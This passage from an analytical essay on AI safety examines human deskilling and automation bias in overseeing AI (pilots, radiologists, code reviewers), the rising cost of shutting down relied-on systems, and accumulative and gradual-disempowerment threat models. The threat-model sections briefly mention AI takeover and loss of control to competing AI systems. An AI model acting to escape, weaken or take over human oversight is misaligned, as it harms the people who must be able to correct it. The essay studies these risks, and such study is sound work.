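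Some of the best evidence that she was right comes from studies of pilots, several of which Gan and Gan (2026) review in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*. In simulator tests by Casner and colleagues, pilots who relied on automation had kept their feel for the controls better than the thinking skills needed for manual flight. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) lists navigation and recall of procedures among the skills that faded. This matters for AI because an overseer's main job is to notice that something is wrong, which is closer to navigating than to moving the controls.

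Another study tested 126 randomly selected airline pilots on a precision approach flown by hand. Recent flight practice predicted their performance better than total flying experience did. Pilots who practise more may differ in other ways, so this doesn't prove that practice improved their performance. In 2013, the American aviation regulator encouraged airlines to have their pilots fly manually more often, citing a rise in handling errors. Three years later, government auditors found that the regulator lacked a good way to know how often pilots did so.

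### Experts who follow wrong advice

A skilled person can still be a poor checker. In an experiment that Sánchez describes, Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Wrong suggestions cut the share of mammograms that inexperienced readers rated correctly from 79.7% to 19.8%. Among very experienced readers, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. Experience therefore helped a good deal, as the oversight argument predicts, but the experts still got most of these cases wrong. (The suggestions were wrong far more often than those of systems in clinical use, and no patient's care depended on the answers.)

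An AI system can also mislead people by failing to flag a problem. Sánchez describes a study in which ten British breast-screening readers examined the same 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers the AI missed, their median detection rate was 71% without AI and 39% with it. This is worrying for oversight because the AI had produced nothing for the readers to question.

Teaching people about AI's weaknesses may not fully protect them from its errors. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases. All had completed 20 hours of training, which included how to evaluate AI output critically. They could consult suggestions from ChatGPT, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. Physicians whose suggestions were free of errors scored 84.9% on average, while those whose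 suggestions contained deliberate errors in three cases scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points.

The trial shows that trained physicians remain vulnerable to bad advice, but not that the training was useless, since every participant had received it. The trial also had no group without AI, so some of the 14-point difference may reflect help that the second group never got rather than harm from the errors. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (2026) describes a study of 223 health professionals that did have a baseline without AI, and wrong AI advice pushed accuracy well below it.

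People may be bad at resisting confident advice from anyone. Sánchez cites an experiment in which physicians did about equally badly whether the same wrong advice came from an AI system or a human expert. Skill seems to offer some protection. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* reports a small breast-imaging simulation in which a higher level of training cut the odds of automation bias by about 90%, though the result needs repeating with more people.

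These studies are decent evidence that recognising bad output takes skill. None followed the same people over time, so they don't show that using AI made anyone worse at checking its output.

### Engineers who review AI-written code

Programmers are a good group to study because many of them now spend their days checking AI-written code. For *How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic*, Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its own engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them. Some feared a "paradox of supervision", in which supervising Claude requires the coding skills they lose by using it. One engineer worried less about losing the skills themselves than about no longer being able to use AI safely. Some deliberately did tasks without Claude to maintain their skills. Others weren't worried, including one who said their skills were certainly fading but could come back if needed.

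Employees gave their employer these opinions under their own names, and nobody tested their skills. But the question has since become more pressing, because by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase, according to the company's *When AI builds itself*.

Engineers elsewhere also find checking hard. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 59% of 203 developers rated understanding and reviewing code they hadn't written as very or extremely demanding. Half of all respondents both agreed that agents reduced their workload and rated at least five of ten supervision activities as very or extremely demanding. According to practitioners quoted in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), part of the difficulty is that reviewers usually check code against what its author meant it to do. But AI-written code has no author to ask,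 so they have to work out the intention from the code itself.

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tracked 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten AI-written changes to public software projects in 2025. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. The average number of comments on specific lines of code fell by 22% between reviewers' first and last tenth of reviews. The AI-written changes weren't getting smaller, and approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over the same months.

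Yu and colleagues think that reviewers had got into the habit of approving. They acknowledge that they did not measure code quality directly, and the coding agents received updates during the study. If the updates improved the code, reviewers would have approved more of it and found less to comment on, so this explanation fits the data almost as well. Even if Yu and colleagues are right, the reviewers had become less attentive, which is different from losing skill. Researchers could separate these explanations by planting known faults in the code and testing the same reviewers every few months, including on days when they are told to expect a fault.

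### Fewer errors, weaker checks

Results can improve even as human checking gets weaker, if the AI improves faster than its reviewers decline. Suppose 10% of a model's outputs are wrong and reviewers catch 80% of the errors, so that 2% of all outputs are uncaught errors. A few years later, a better model is wrong only 1% of the time, but the reviewers have lost practice and catch only 40% of its errors. Uncaught errors have still fallen to 0.6% of outputs.

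| | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs that are wrong | 10% | 1% |
| Errors that reviewers catch | 80% | 40% |
| Outputs that are wrong and get through | 2% | 0.6% |
| Chance that a particular fault gets past a reviewer | 20% | 60% |
| Average number of times a recurring fault gets through before anyone catches it | 0.25 | 1.5 |

Everyday quality depends on the rate of wrong decisions, which fell from 2% to 0.6%. A customer of the insurer is less than a third as likely to get a wrong decision as before, and it makes no difference to them whether the improvement came from the model or the reviewer. A manager who looked only at this figure would reasonably conclude that the loss of skill had done no harm.

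Uncaught errors can become more numerous even as the error rate falls, if output grows fast enough. Anthropic's typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If an organisation's output grew that much while its rate of uncaught errors fell from 2% to 0.6%, it would have 2.4 times as many uncaught errors as before.

For catastrophic risk, the chance of catching a particular fault matters more than the average error rate. A systematic fault is one that the model repeats whenever certain conditions arise, such as a flaw in how it controls a power grid during a rare kind of storm. Such a fault may add almost nothing to the average error rate, and the average doesn't show that the reviewers are half as likely as they used to be to catch the fault when the storm comes.

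Repeated review helps if the first few failures are survivable. If ten reviewers each have an independent 40% chance of spotting a fault, the chance that all ten miss it is about 0.6%. The danger is greatest when the first failure does irreversible damage, or when all the reviewers miss the fault for the same reason, perhaps because they learned the job with the same tool.

The argument also depends on how common dangerous faults are. Reviewers are now three times as likely to miss one, so people are worse off unless such faults have become less than a third as common. If dangerous faults became rarer at the same rate as ordinary errors, which fell tenfold in this example, the risk of catastrophe would have fallen too. They may not become rarer that quickly, because developers mostly fix errors that turn up in tests and complaints, and faults that appear only under rare conditions seldom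 turn up there. But this is a guess about future systems, and the whole case for a growing danger depends on it.

The halving of the catch rate is also an invented figure. The Polish colonoscopy study found a relative fall of about a fifth, which would lower an 80% catch rate to 63%. Reviewers would then miss 37% of faults instead of 20%, so the danger would grow unless the number of such faults fell by about 46% or more.

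### Can AI do the checking?

People can get help with checking AI. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), 72 physicians diagnosed cases with suggestions from ChatGPT, half of which contained deliberate errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy and a traffic light showing how accurate three other models rated each suggestion. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

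Software companies already use AI to review code. Anthropic's product announcement, *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026), reports that the share of the company's code changes receiving substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54% once AI agents reviewed them. A person still decides whether to approve each change. Anthropic also ran an automated reviewer over its old code and found that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its chatbot's website.

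An AI reviewer that caught a third of the faults people missed would be useful, but not enough in the example above. The chance of a fault getting past both the human and AI reviewers would be 40%, still twice the original 20%. The AI would have to catch two-thirds to make up for the human reviewers' lost skill. AI reviewers are improving quickly and may well reach that level, if they haven't already.

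Faults that the AI reviewer also misses are a harder problem. Two models trained on similar data may share a blind spot, and people check less well where the AI has flagged nothing, as the British breast-screening readers showed. Bainbridge raised the same problem in 1983 when she asked who would notice if an alarm system stopped working.

A better AI checker can also give an organisation less reason to keep its people in practice. Gan and Gan show this with a mathematical model of an organisation that weighs the cost of training against the cost of errors. While a good checker is working, extra human skill catches few additional errors, so the organisation stops paying for it. In their illustration, which uses assumed numbers rather than data, an organisation with the best checker detects 99.3% of errors while the checker works but only 21.5% when it first fails. With the weakest checker,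 the figures are 86.8% and 75.0%. The managers foresee the loss of skill and accept it because doing so saves money on average. The gap shrinks to six points after ten periods of retraining, but that could be too late for a fault that does its damage at once.

### Whose skill, and which skill?

Controlling AI may require only a small number of skilled people. Most people can't run a nuclear reactor, so they rely on licensed operators. American rules require those operators to work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts every three months to keep an active licence, and to pass an operating test each year. A country could use similar rules to keep a few thousand AI overseers skilled, even if everyone else could do little without AI.

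This reply greatly narrows the oversight argument. If the worst dangers come from the most advanced models, the skills that matter most are probably those of engineers at AI companies, people who test models for governments, and operators of critical infrastructure. A student who never learns to write essays has lost something, but it is hard to see how that loss makes an AI system harder to control.

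But specialists have to start as beginners. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 62% of developers agreed that code review offered less opportunity for mentoring than before, and 19% disagreed. If junior engineers stop learning from senior ones, the supply of specialists could shrink years before anyone notices a shortage.

Overseers may also need different skills from those people are losing. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions in which people worked with its coding agent. Knowing the subject of the task mattered more than being a programmer. Novices in the subject met the strictest test of success in 15% of sessions, compared with 28% to 33% for people at intermediate level or above. In sessions that produced code, software professionals succeeded only slightly more often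 than others (34% against 29%). An accountant who knows what the figures should look like may therefore supervise an accounting program quite well without being able to write one.

But directing an AI system successfully is different from catching its mistakes. In that study, a model rated success from signs in the transcript, such as passed tests or a satisfied user, so a fault that nobody noticed would count as a success. In some jobs, the skill that fades is the one people need to oversee the AI. A doctor who checks a colonoscopy aid has to spot the growths it missed, which is the skill the Polish study measured. Shen and Tamkin found their widest gap on questions about finding faults in code.

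### The cost of stopping

Recognising a fault helps only if someone then acts on it. According to the stopping argument, the more an institution needs an AI system, the more it loses by pausing or withdrawing it, so people will wait longer to do so.

Suppose the insurer suspects that its claims tool is rejecting valid claims. If it is, leaving the tool on will do £1 million of harm. In the first month, while the old staff are still there, switching it off to investigate would cost £10,000, so an insurer weighing these sums would stop if it thought the chance of a fault was above 1%. After the staff have left, stopping would cost £500,000, and the insurer would wait until the chance was above 50%. The tool would go on rejecting claims while the insurer gathered more evidence. In general, stopping is worthwhile when the probability of a fault exceeds *C*/*H*, where *C* is the cost of stopping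 and *H* is the harm from carrying on.

The threshold for stopping the tool rises when the cost of stopping grows faster than the harm from leaving a faulty tool on, as it does when an organisation loses its fallback capacity. Greater use doesn't raise the threshold by itself. If the insurer handled ten times as many claims with the tool, both the cost of stopping and the harm would grow, and the threshold might not move. The threshold rises further if other people bear the harm. An insurer that expected to pay only £100,000 of the £1 million wouldn't choose to spend £500,000 on stopping, even if it were certain of the fault.

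Bainbridge also distinguished processes that operators can simply shut down from those they have to keep stable, like an aircraft in flight. Where shutting down is simple and cheap, she recommended doing it automatically. An office that can no longer work by hand is somewhat closer to the aircraft case, because it is harder to shut down its automated systems without disrupting its work.

The events of 2026 are a weak test of this argument. The Pentagon staff who put off giving up Claude were waiting for a contract dispute to end, not ignoring a warning that the model was dangerous, and the customers who lost Anthropic's two newest models in June had only just begun to use them.

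Product warnings would make a better test. When a supplier tells a hundred hospitals on the same day that its scan-reading tool has a serious fault, researchers could record how long each hospital takes to switch it off and how many of its staff can read scans unaided. Longer delays at hospitals with fewer such staff would support the argument, and equal delays across all hospitals would count against it. Hospitals that neglected to keep these staff might be slow in general, so comparing the same hospital's responses before and after it lost them would be better still.

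The argument applies less clearly to a pause in AI development. In June 2026, Anthropic said the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause work on the most advanced models, Scientific American reported. Hospitals and insurers could keep their present tools during such a pause, so their dependence wouldn't make it much harder. Dependence matters more if the dangerous system is already in use, and AI companies may be among the most dependent users. If Anthropic came to suspect the model that writes most of its code, withdrawing it would slow the engineers who had to find out what was wrong.

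## Can present harms add up to a catastrophe?

If people get worse at checking AI systems and slower to stop them, one dangerous system could cause a catastrophe before anyone catches it. Another argument is that, even without such a system, many smaller harms could build up and interact until a society can no longer recover from a shock. This is called *accumulative risk*. If this risk is real, even someone who cares only about catastrophe has a reason to study some of the harm that AI does now.

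"Build up" can mean three things. Suppose a region's hospitals use AI to read scans, and the AI fails for a week in which 1,000 scans arrive. Staff who have stayed in practice could read 800 themselves, leaving 200 patients waiting. Staff who have lost practice could read only 300, leaving 700 waiting.

Harms *sum* when, for example, the same problem occurs in ten regions and ten times as many people wait. Harms *interact* when they do more damage together than separately. In this example, deskilling alone delays nobody and an outage alone delays 200 patients, but together they delay 700. Harms pass a *threshold* when recovery fails, for instance because too few people can still read scans to train the next group.

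Enough missed cancers could cause society-wide harm just by adding up. But the main arguments about accumulation concern *existential catastrophe*, meaning human extinction or a loss from which humanity never recovers. Harms can add up and interact without causing such a catastrophe, because a society can suffer terribly and still rebuild.

### A slow path to collapse

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts two ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe. Under the *decisive* hypothesis, a superintelligent AI causes the catastrophe abruptly. In the standard example, a system told to make paperclips seizes the world's resources to make more of them. Under the *accumulative* hypothesis, smaller disruptions gradually weaken a society's resilience "until a triggering event causes unrecoverable collapse".

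According to the accumulative hypothesis, many different AI systems each do limited damage in one part of society. The damage spreads through the links between the economy, politics and the military, and disruptions from different sources amplify one another. As these disruptions accumulate, society gets worse at correcting itself, so a shock it would once have survived becomes fatal.

Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a story set in 2040, which she calls the "perfect storm MISTER". The letters stand for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and the erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. By then, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and deepfakes have made rational public debate almost impossible. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. Markets crash and people riot. Years of disinformation have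 left the public too divided to restore order, and governments are too busy with their own crises to help each other. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

Deskilling and institutional dependence could both matter once the power goes out, though neither is among the five risks. Dependence would determine how many hospitals and banks stop working along with their AI systems, and deskilling would help determine how long they stay shut and whether engineers could restart the grid by hand.

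The story shows how harms could interact better than it shows why they would be irreversible. Kasirzadeh answers the objection that past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity by saying that the modern world is far more tightly connected. Her example, Covid-19, is good evidence that a local crisis can quickly become a global one. But economies and health services largely recovered from the pandemic, and her hypothesis requires a case where they don't recover.

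Kasirzadeh also compares accumulating AI harms to greenhouse gases, since each emission is minor but the total can change the climate irreversibly. Climate scientists can measure the carbon dioxide in the air, but nobody has a comparable measure of a society's resilience. She leaves finding the critical thresholds to later work.

### Losing influence without a collapse

People could also lose control of their future during an economic boom. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue as follows:

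1. Economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well today, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
2. People keep them that way partly through deliberate choices, such as voting, and partly because these systems can't run without human work and thought.
3. If AI replaces that work and thought, people lose influence of both kinds.
4. Where these systems already reward things that are bad for people, AI may pursue the rewards more effectively than people did.
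5. Losing influence over one system makes it harder to keep influence over the others.
6. People could therefore end up permanently unable to command resources or affect what happens to them, and perhaps unable to survive.

Companies make what people want because people have money to spend, and most people earn that money by working. About 60% of American GDP goes to pay for labour. If AI did the work, companies would have less reason to produce what ordinary people need.

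States need citizens to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in armies, and any of these people can refuse. Kulveit and colleagues point to states that live on oil revenue, which can more easily ignore their citizens. This suggests that needing citizens helps keep a state responsive to them, but Norway has plenty of oil and has remained a democracy, so that need can't be the only reason states stay responsive.

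Ideas that badly harmed the communities holding them have tended to disappear when those communities failed. But an ideology that AI systems could spread among themselves would not need healthy human followers to persist.

Using one system to repair another may only move the problem. For example, if a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people will depend on the state for money while the state no longer depends on their taxes.

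In this argument, deskilling happens through what Kulveit and colleagues call *anticipatory disinvestment*. Firms and individuals stop investing in skills that they expect AI to take over, which leaves fewer capable people and makes it more likely that AI will take over those skills. For example, a student might give up on translation before AI translates well enough to replace her. Institutional dependence happens through competition, because a firm that keeps people in charge of its decisions may lose business to one that doesn't.

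Still, people in this scenario lose influence because their work is no longer needed, not because they lose skill. A radiologist no hospital needs has lost her bargaining power even if she reads scans as well as ever. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) maps the scenario as a chain of events involving lost income rather than lost skill: AI spreads, people lose their jobs, and then they can't afford to live.

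*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines permanent disempowerment by two conditions: people have lost meaningful influence, and they have no realistic means of restoring it. The paper also makes clear that dependence need not lead to permanent disempowerment. Deskilling and the loss of fallback capacity mainly affect the second condition, because people could take work back from AI systems that served them badly, or credibly threaten to, if they had kept their skills, but not if they had never learned to do the work.

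History gives some support to the claim that systems serve people partly because they need them. The later steps of the argument are predictions about AI that outcompetes people at nearly everything, and nobody can test them directly yet. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, suggests an earlier stage that researchers could observe. Before AI competes with people directly, people working with AI will probably compete with people working alone. If those working with AI win even though their work reflects human values less faithfully, people could start to lose influence while they still have jobs. The study looks for disempowerment in particular situations, which it distinguishes from the more permanent, structural kind that Kulveit and colleagues fear.

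### Harms that make one another worse

A *polycrisis* is a set of crises that together do more damage than the sum of their separate effects. Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, sets out the threat from AI in three claims: AI will cause several distinct harms, such as cyberattacks, disinformation, accidents and unemployment; these harms will interact and become much worse than they would have been separately; and the result will be bad enough to cause or constitute an existential catastrophe. He assumes that, at least at first, no single actor dominates the world and change is slow enough for people to follow.

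His main mechanism is that some harms use up a society's capacity to deal with others. Inequality can cause unrest that weakens governments. Dealing with one emergency takes staff and money from the next, as dealing with Covid did in Britain's health service. Rich people who can buy protection have less reason to fix the underlying problem, and disinformation makes it harder for everyone else to agree on what the problem is.

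Bales mentions deskilling only in passing, as one reason people might fail to intervene if AI systems were running society badly. Deskilling could also reduce capacity, as unrest and exhaustion do. A hospital whose staff can't read scans unaided is less able to cope with any emergency, including one that has nothing to do with AI.

Harms do interact on a small scale. At the accounting firm where staff forgot how to handle fixed assets, the loss of skill did no visible damage until the firm also lost the software. But that was one firm, and nobody has shown that deskilling makes disinformation or unemployment worse across a society.

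Interactions can also reduce harm. Bales acknowledges that a dramatic AI accident might lead to regulation that prevents other harms. He sets such effects aside, along with most of AI's benefits, because he wants to explore how things could go badly wrong, as NASA does before a space mission. This is a sensible way to find risks but a poor way to estimate them, because an estimate also has to include whatever reduces harm, such as a spacecraft's backup systems.

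He describes three routes from polycrisis to catastrophe: extreme concentration of power, loss of control to many competing AI systems, and an AI takeover made easier by a weakened society. He calls all three speculative and claims only that they are plausible enough to deserve study.

### Is there a point of no return?

In *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, the economists Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) use a mathematical model to study when a gradual decline in knowledge would turn into a collapse. In their model, a person who works through a problem learns something about their own case and also adds a little to general knowledge. AI advice gives the person an answer but adds nothing to general knowledge. If the advice is accurate enough and people cut their own effort sharply in response, general knowledge eventually vanishes.

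Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, give a simplified version:

G′ = (1 − δ)G + λe

Here G is the stock of general knowledge on a scale from 0 to 1, and G′ is the stock one period later. δ is the share of knowledge lost each period, *e* is people's average effort, and λ is how much knowledge each unit of effort adds. The stock stops changing when gains equal losses, at G = λe/δ.

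If effort doesn't depend on knowledge, this equation has no threshold. When AI halves people's effort, their knowledge gradually halves too, and it recovers when the effort returns. A threshold can appear if effort also depends on knowledge, perhaps because people who understand too little gain nothing from trying.

Suppose δ and λ are both 0.1, so knowledge settles at the same value as effort. Suppose also that effort drops to 0.1 whenever knowledge is below 0.5.

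| Effort while knowledge is at least 0.5 | Where knowledge settles | Sudden loss that would start a collapse |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.8 | More than 0.3 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | More than 0.1 |
| 0.4 | 0.1 | None needed |

This is a small-scale example of the accumulative hypothesis. As people lean more on AI, they lose some of their safety margin, which they may not notice, and a smaller shock can then cause a collapse. Eventually the collapse happens without a shock. Taking the AI away afterwards wouldn't reverse it, because knowledge would still be below 0.5. Somebody would have to pay people to learn until knowledge rose back above that level.

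I put the drop at 0.5 in by hand, so the example can't show that real societies have such a threshold.

The thresholds in published models follow from assumptions about how people learn. *Predictive Assistance and the Temporal Dynamics of Exploratory Compression* (2026) presents a model in which people's capacity to adapt has a minimum viable level. Below that level, the capacity keeps falling even though a healthy state is still possible.

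*A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) tracks people's ability to reason about new problems alongside their stored knowledge. In this model, the stable healthy state can disappear if reasoning contributes less to knowledge than it used to. If stored knowledge starts to hold reasoning back, reasoning and knowledge can instead rise and fall in a repeating cycle.

The crucial number in Acemoglu and colleagues' model is how sharply people cut their effort as AI improves, and Kallel and El Louadi point out that Acemoglu and colleagues did not estimate it. If curiosity or professional duty keeps people making an effort, collapse is unlikely. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that the model has no overlapping generations and argues that including them would change its results about stability. For example, older doctors in a hospital might teach a skill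 that their younger colleagues had lost, though only until the older doctors retired.

There is some evidence of decline. Kallel and El Louadi cite a study of Stack Overflow, a public website where programmers answer each other's questions. The number of questions fell by about a quarter in the six months after ChatGPT's release, relative to comparable platforms. Programmers may be adding less to common knowledge, or they may be doing the same reasoning in private chats and company documents. They may also be spending the time they save on harder problems and sharing what they learn. Even if common knowledge is shrinking, that is not evidence of a threshold.

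Passing a threshold would not have to be final either. A summary from MIT describes a remedy based on Acemoglu and colleagues' model: a temporary moratorium on AI agents to rebuild public knowledge above the tipping point, then a permanent cap on the AI's accuracy. Kallel and El Louadi think such a cap is politically infeasible. But to argue that a knowledge collapse would be an existential catastrophe, one would have to show that no government could ever intervene successfully. Kulveit and colleagues' argument about states that stop serving their citizens might explain why none could, but it is unproven.

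### Would societies adapt?

People usually respond when a technology hurts them. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that Kasirzadeh, and Kulveit and colleagues, describe feedback that worsens harms but leave out feedback that would correct them. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and Hollywood writers drew attention to their demands about AI by striking in 2023. Europe, China and the United States also have very different institutions, so he doubts that they would all slide into disempowerment in the same way.

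The criticism is fair but slightly overstated. Kasirzadeh's diagram of the accumulative path allows for local recoveries, and Kulveit and colleagues explain why resistance might fail. For instance, AI would help a state predict and suppress unrest. Jedlička grants that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived, and he warns against assuming that societies will always escape because they have escaped before.

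People are also less likely to protest deskilling than unemployment. Workers know at once when they lose a job, but an accountant may welcome software that does the tedious part of the work. If nobody feels harmed until the tool fails, there may be no pressure to correct the problem in time.

The accounting firm and the Pentagon both recovered once they noticed the problem, but the firm had help from consultants and the Pentagon from rival AI companies. If every accounting firm in the country had lost the same skill at once, consultants would have been much harder to find. These cases are therefore good evidence that organisations can recover from isolated failures, but weak evidence about a failure that hits everyone together.

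Slow change would give people more time. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did, because organisations must change how they work before they can make full use of it. Some organisations, such as Anthropic, have already moved much faster, but a software company is probably the easiest place to adopt AI. Hospitals and courts may take far longer.

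If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, Kulveit and colleagues' scenario becomes less likely, or at least more distant, since it depends on AI replacing people in almost every role. Slow change is less reassuring about deskilling, because thirty years would be long enough for nearly every doctor who trained without an AI aid to retire.

A society may also be poor at adapting before AI arrives. Kulveit and colleagues start from societies whose institutions serve people fairly well. One objection is that poor schooling, distrusted media and unresponsive governments are preconditions of disempowerment as well as possible results of it. In the United States, the share of adults at the lowest levels of literacy rose from 19% in 2017 to 28% in 2023, according to the National Center for Education Statistics. This rise came too early for chatbots to be the main cause.

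If this objection is right, disempowerment is more likely, because weak institutions would hand over more work to AI and notice fewer mistakes. But AI would also be a smaller part of the explanation. If people can't question an AI system because their schools were bad, improving the schools might do more good than changing the AI.

All these scenarios are hard to disprove. Kulveit and colleagues expect the early stages to look like prosperity, so a booming economy isn't evidence against their scenario. They propose measurements such as AI's share of GDP and the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems. A rising figure would show that people were handing over work, but not that they couldn't take it back.

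Recovery times would be a more direct test. Many systems recover more slowly from small shocks as they approach a tipping point. The threshold claim would look more plausible if hospitals took longer each year to return to normal after similar AI outages, and weaker if they didn't.

### Which harms does the argument let in?

Hazra, Majumder and Chakrabarty (2025), in *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work*, want the field to focus much more on jobs and on people's control over their working lives. They cite a finding that posts for writing and coding jobs in online labour markets fell by 21% after ChatGPT's introduction. They also worry that students who rely on AI will learn less. They connect these harms to the field's usual concerns by citing Kulveit and colleagues' argument that replacing human labour could weaken people's influence over society.

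That connection supports only part of their case. Mass unemployment could plausibly lead to disempowerment, so helping displaced workers might reduce the risk. But Hazra and colleagues also want AI companies to pay the artists and writers whose work they use for training. This may well be fair, though it is hard to see how unpaid royalties would leave humanity unable to recover from a disaster. Their better argument for royalties is that artists and writers are being wronged now, which doesn't depend on any link to catastrophe.

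The same limit applies to deskilling and dependence. Grid engineers who can no longer restart a power station by hand matter in all three scenarios, because a long blackout would make almost every other crisis worse. The loss of scan-reading skills across a country might matter too. One doctor missing a cancer after the hospital turns off its AI aid would not, nor would one insurer paying its claims a week late. Kasirzadeh herself notes that not all social risks have existential implications.

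Someone who holds the catastrophic conception can therefore accept the whole accumulative argument and still exclude most present-day harms from AI safety. Even the harms they include would count only as long as the evidence linked them to catastrophe. If researchers found that hospitals regain lost skills within months, the deskilling of radiologists would no longer count as a step toward catastrophe, and a field concerned only with catastrophe would have no further reason to study it. Under the broad conception, the cancers that radiologists missed in those months would still be sufficient reason to study it.

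## Should scarce safety effort go to these harms?

A harm can be part of AI safety without being what the field's next researcher should work on. Medicine covers the common cold, but few people would move a cancer researcher onto it. Someone who holds the broad conception can consider deskilling a safety problem and still want nearly everyone in the field to work on catastrophe. People who hold the catastrophic conception might spare a few researchers for deskilling if they think it weakens human oversight enough to justify the effort.

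Whether scarce safety effort should go to deskilling and institutional dependence depends on how much harm one more person would prevent by working on them rather than on something else. Nobody can calculate this with much confidence, but trying to do so shows which disagreements affect the decision.

### What would one more researcher achieve?

80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* helps people who want to do good with their careers compare problems. Its criteria are scale (how much harm a problem does), neglectedness (how few people work on it), solvability, also called tractability (how far extra effort would reduce it), and the person's own fit for the work. *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems* defines solvability more exactly, as the percentage of a problem that would be solved by doubling the resources put into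 it. Doubling might reduce the damage by 10% or more for an easy problem, but by only 1% for a hard one.

Call the scale of a problem *S*, the share that a doubling would solve *s*, and the number of people already working on it *N*. One more person supplies about 1/*N* of a doubling, so the harm they prevent is roughly

S × s / N.

Suppose a catastrophe that would kill a billion people has a 1% chance of happening in the next decade, so the expected toll is 10 million deaths. If a thousand people are working to prevent it, and doubling their number would cut the risk from 1% to 0.99%, one more researcher would save about 100 lives on average. Suppose also that deskilling will cause 100,000 deaths in the same decade, that 50 people work on it, and that doubling their number would prevent a tenth of those deaths. One more researcher on deskilling would then save about 200 lives on average.

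All these numbers are invented, and small changes to them reverse the answer.

| Assumptions | Lives saved by one more researcher on catastrophe | Lives saved by one more researcher on deskilling |
|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | 100 | 200 |
| The chance of catastrophe is 5% | 500 | 200 |
| The chance is 5%, but doubling the effort cuts the risk by only a thousandth | 50 | 200 |
| Original numbers, but 1,000 people already work on deskilling | 100 | 10 |
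| The chance is 5%, and 1% of that risk comes from lost human skill | 500 | 1,200 |

With the other original numbers unchanged, the two options are equal when the chance of catastrophe is 2%. Well-informed people disagree about that chance by far more than the difference between 1% and 5%. They know even less about how much doubling the effort would reduce it, and some work could make things worse, for instance by helping developers build more capable models.

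Extinction would kill about eight billion people, not one billion, and the figure is far larger if you also count the people who would never be born. With eight billion deaths, work on catastrophe comes out ahead in the first four rows. Work on deskilling still comes out ahead in the last row, because a larger catastrophe raises the value of both kinds of work. So for someone who gives extinction its full weight, the best argument for studying deskilling is probably that deskilling makes extinction more likely. There is little evidence for that link, and the 1% in the table is a guess.

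The calculation also applies only to the next researcher, because each additional person working on deskilling adds less than the one before. With the original numbers, the advantage disappears once 100 people are working on it, so the field would move 50 more people there and then stop. Even someone enthusiastic about deskilling research could accept that most of the field should work on something else.

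### Who already works on deskilling?

In the fourth row of the table, deskilling looks like a poor choice only because many people already study it, but hardly anyone does at technical AI conferences. Chalkidis and Søgaard searched 2025 papers and found more than 2,000 on safety, up from about 600 in 2022, but none on deskilling. They found a similar pattern in the documents that seven developers published about their models, and at a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency, where one might expect more interest in how AI affects its users.

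Chalkidis and Søgaard searched for deskilling with only three terms, "offload", "deskill" and "skill degradation". The search would have found a paper like Shen and Tamkin's *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* only if the abstract used one of these terms, because the title uses none of them. Chalkidis and Søgaard also had too many conference papers to check the matches by hand, and say they care more about the general trend than the exact numbers.

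The safety papers are also not mainly about catastrophe. The total includes any paper that matched a search term for a particular harm, and the largest groups concern false information and discrimination. These counts don't support Hazra and colleagues' description of safety researchers as focused primarily on misuse and existential risk, at least for conference papers. A researcher who moved to deskilling might therefore be leaving work on chatbots that get facts wrong, rather than work on catastrophe.

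*Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact* argues that neglect is a weak sign of an opportunity when the people who passed over the problem are well informed and share your values, because they may have looked at it and found little they could do. Neglect is a better sign if they had other priorities.

Chalkidis and Søgaard's explanations for the neglect of deskilling have opposite implications for whether more researchers should study it. If legal and commercial pressures are to blame, nobody has judged deskilling to be unimportant or hopeless, and there may be useful work that nobody has tried. If researchers avoid deskilling because it is hard to study, an additional researcher would achieve less than the neglect alone would suggest.

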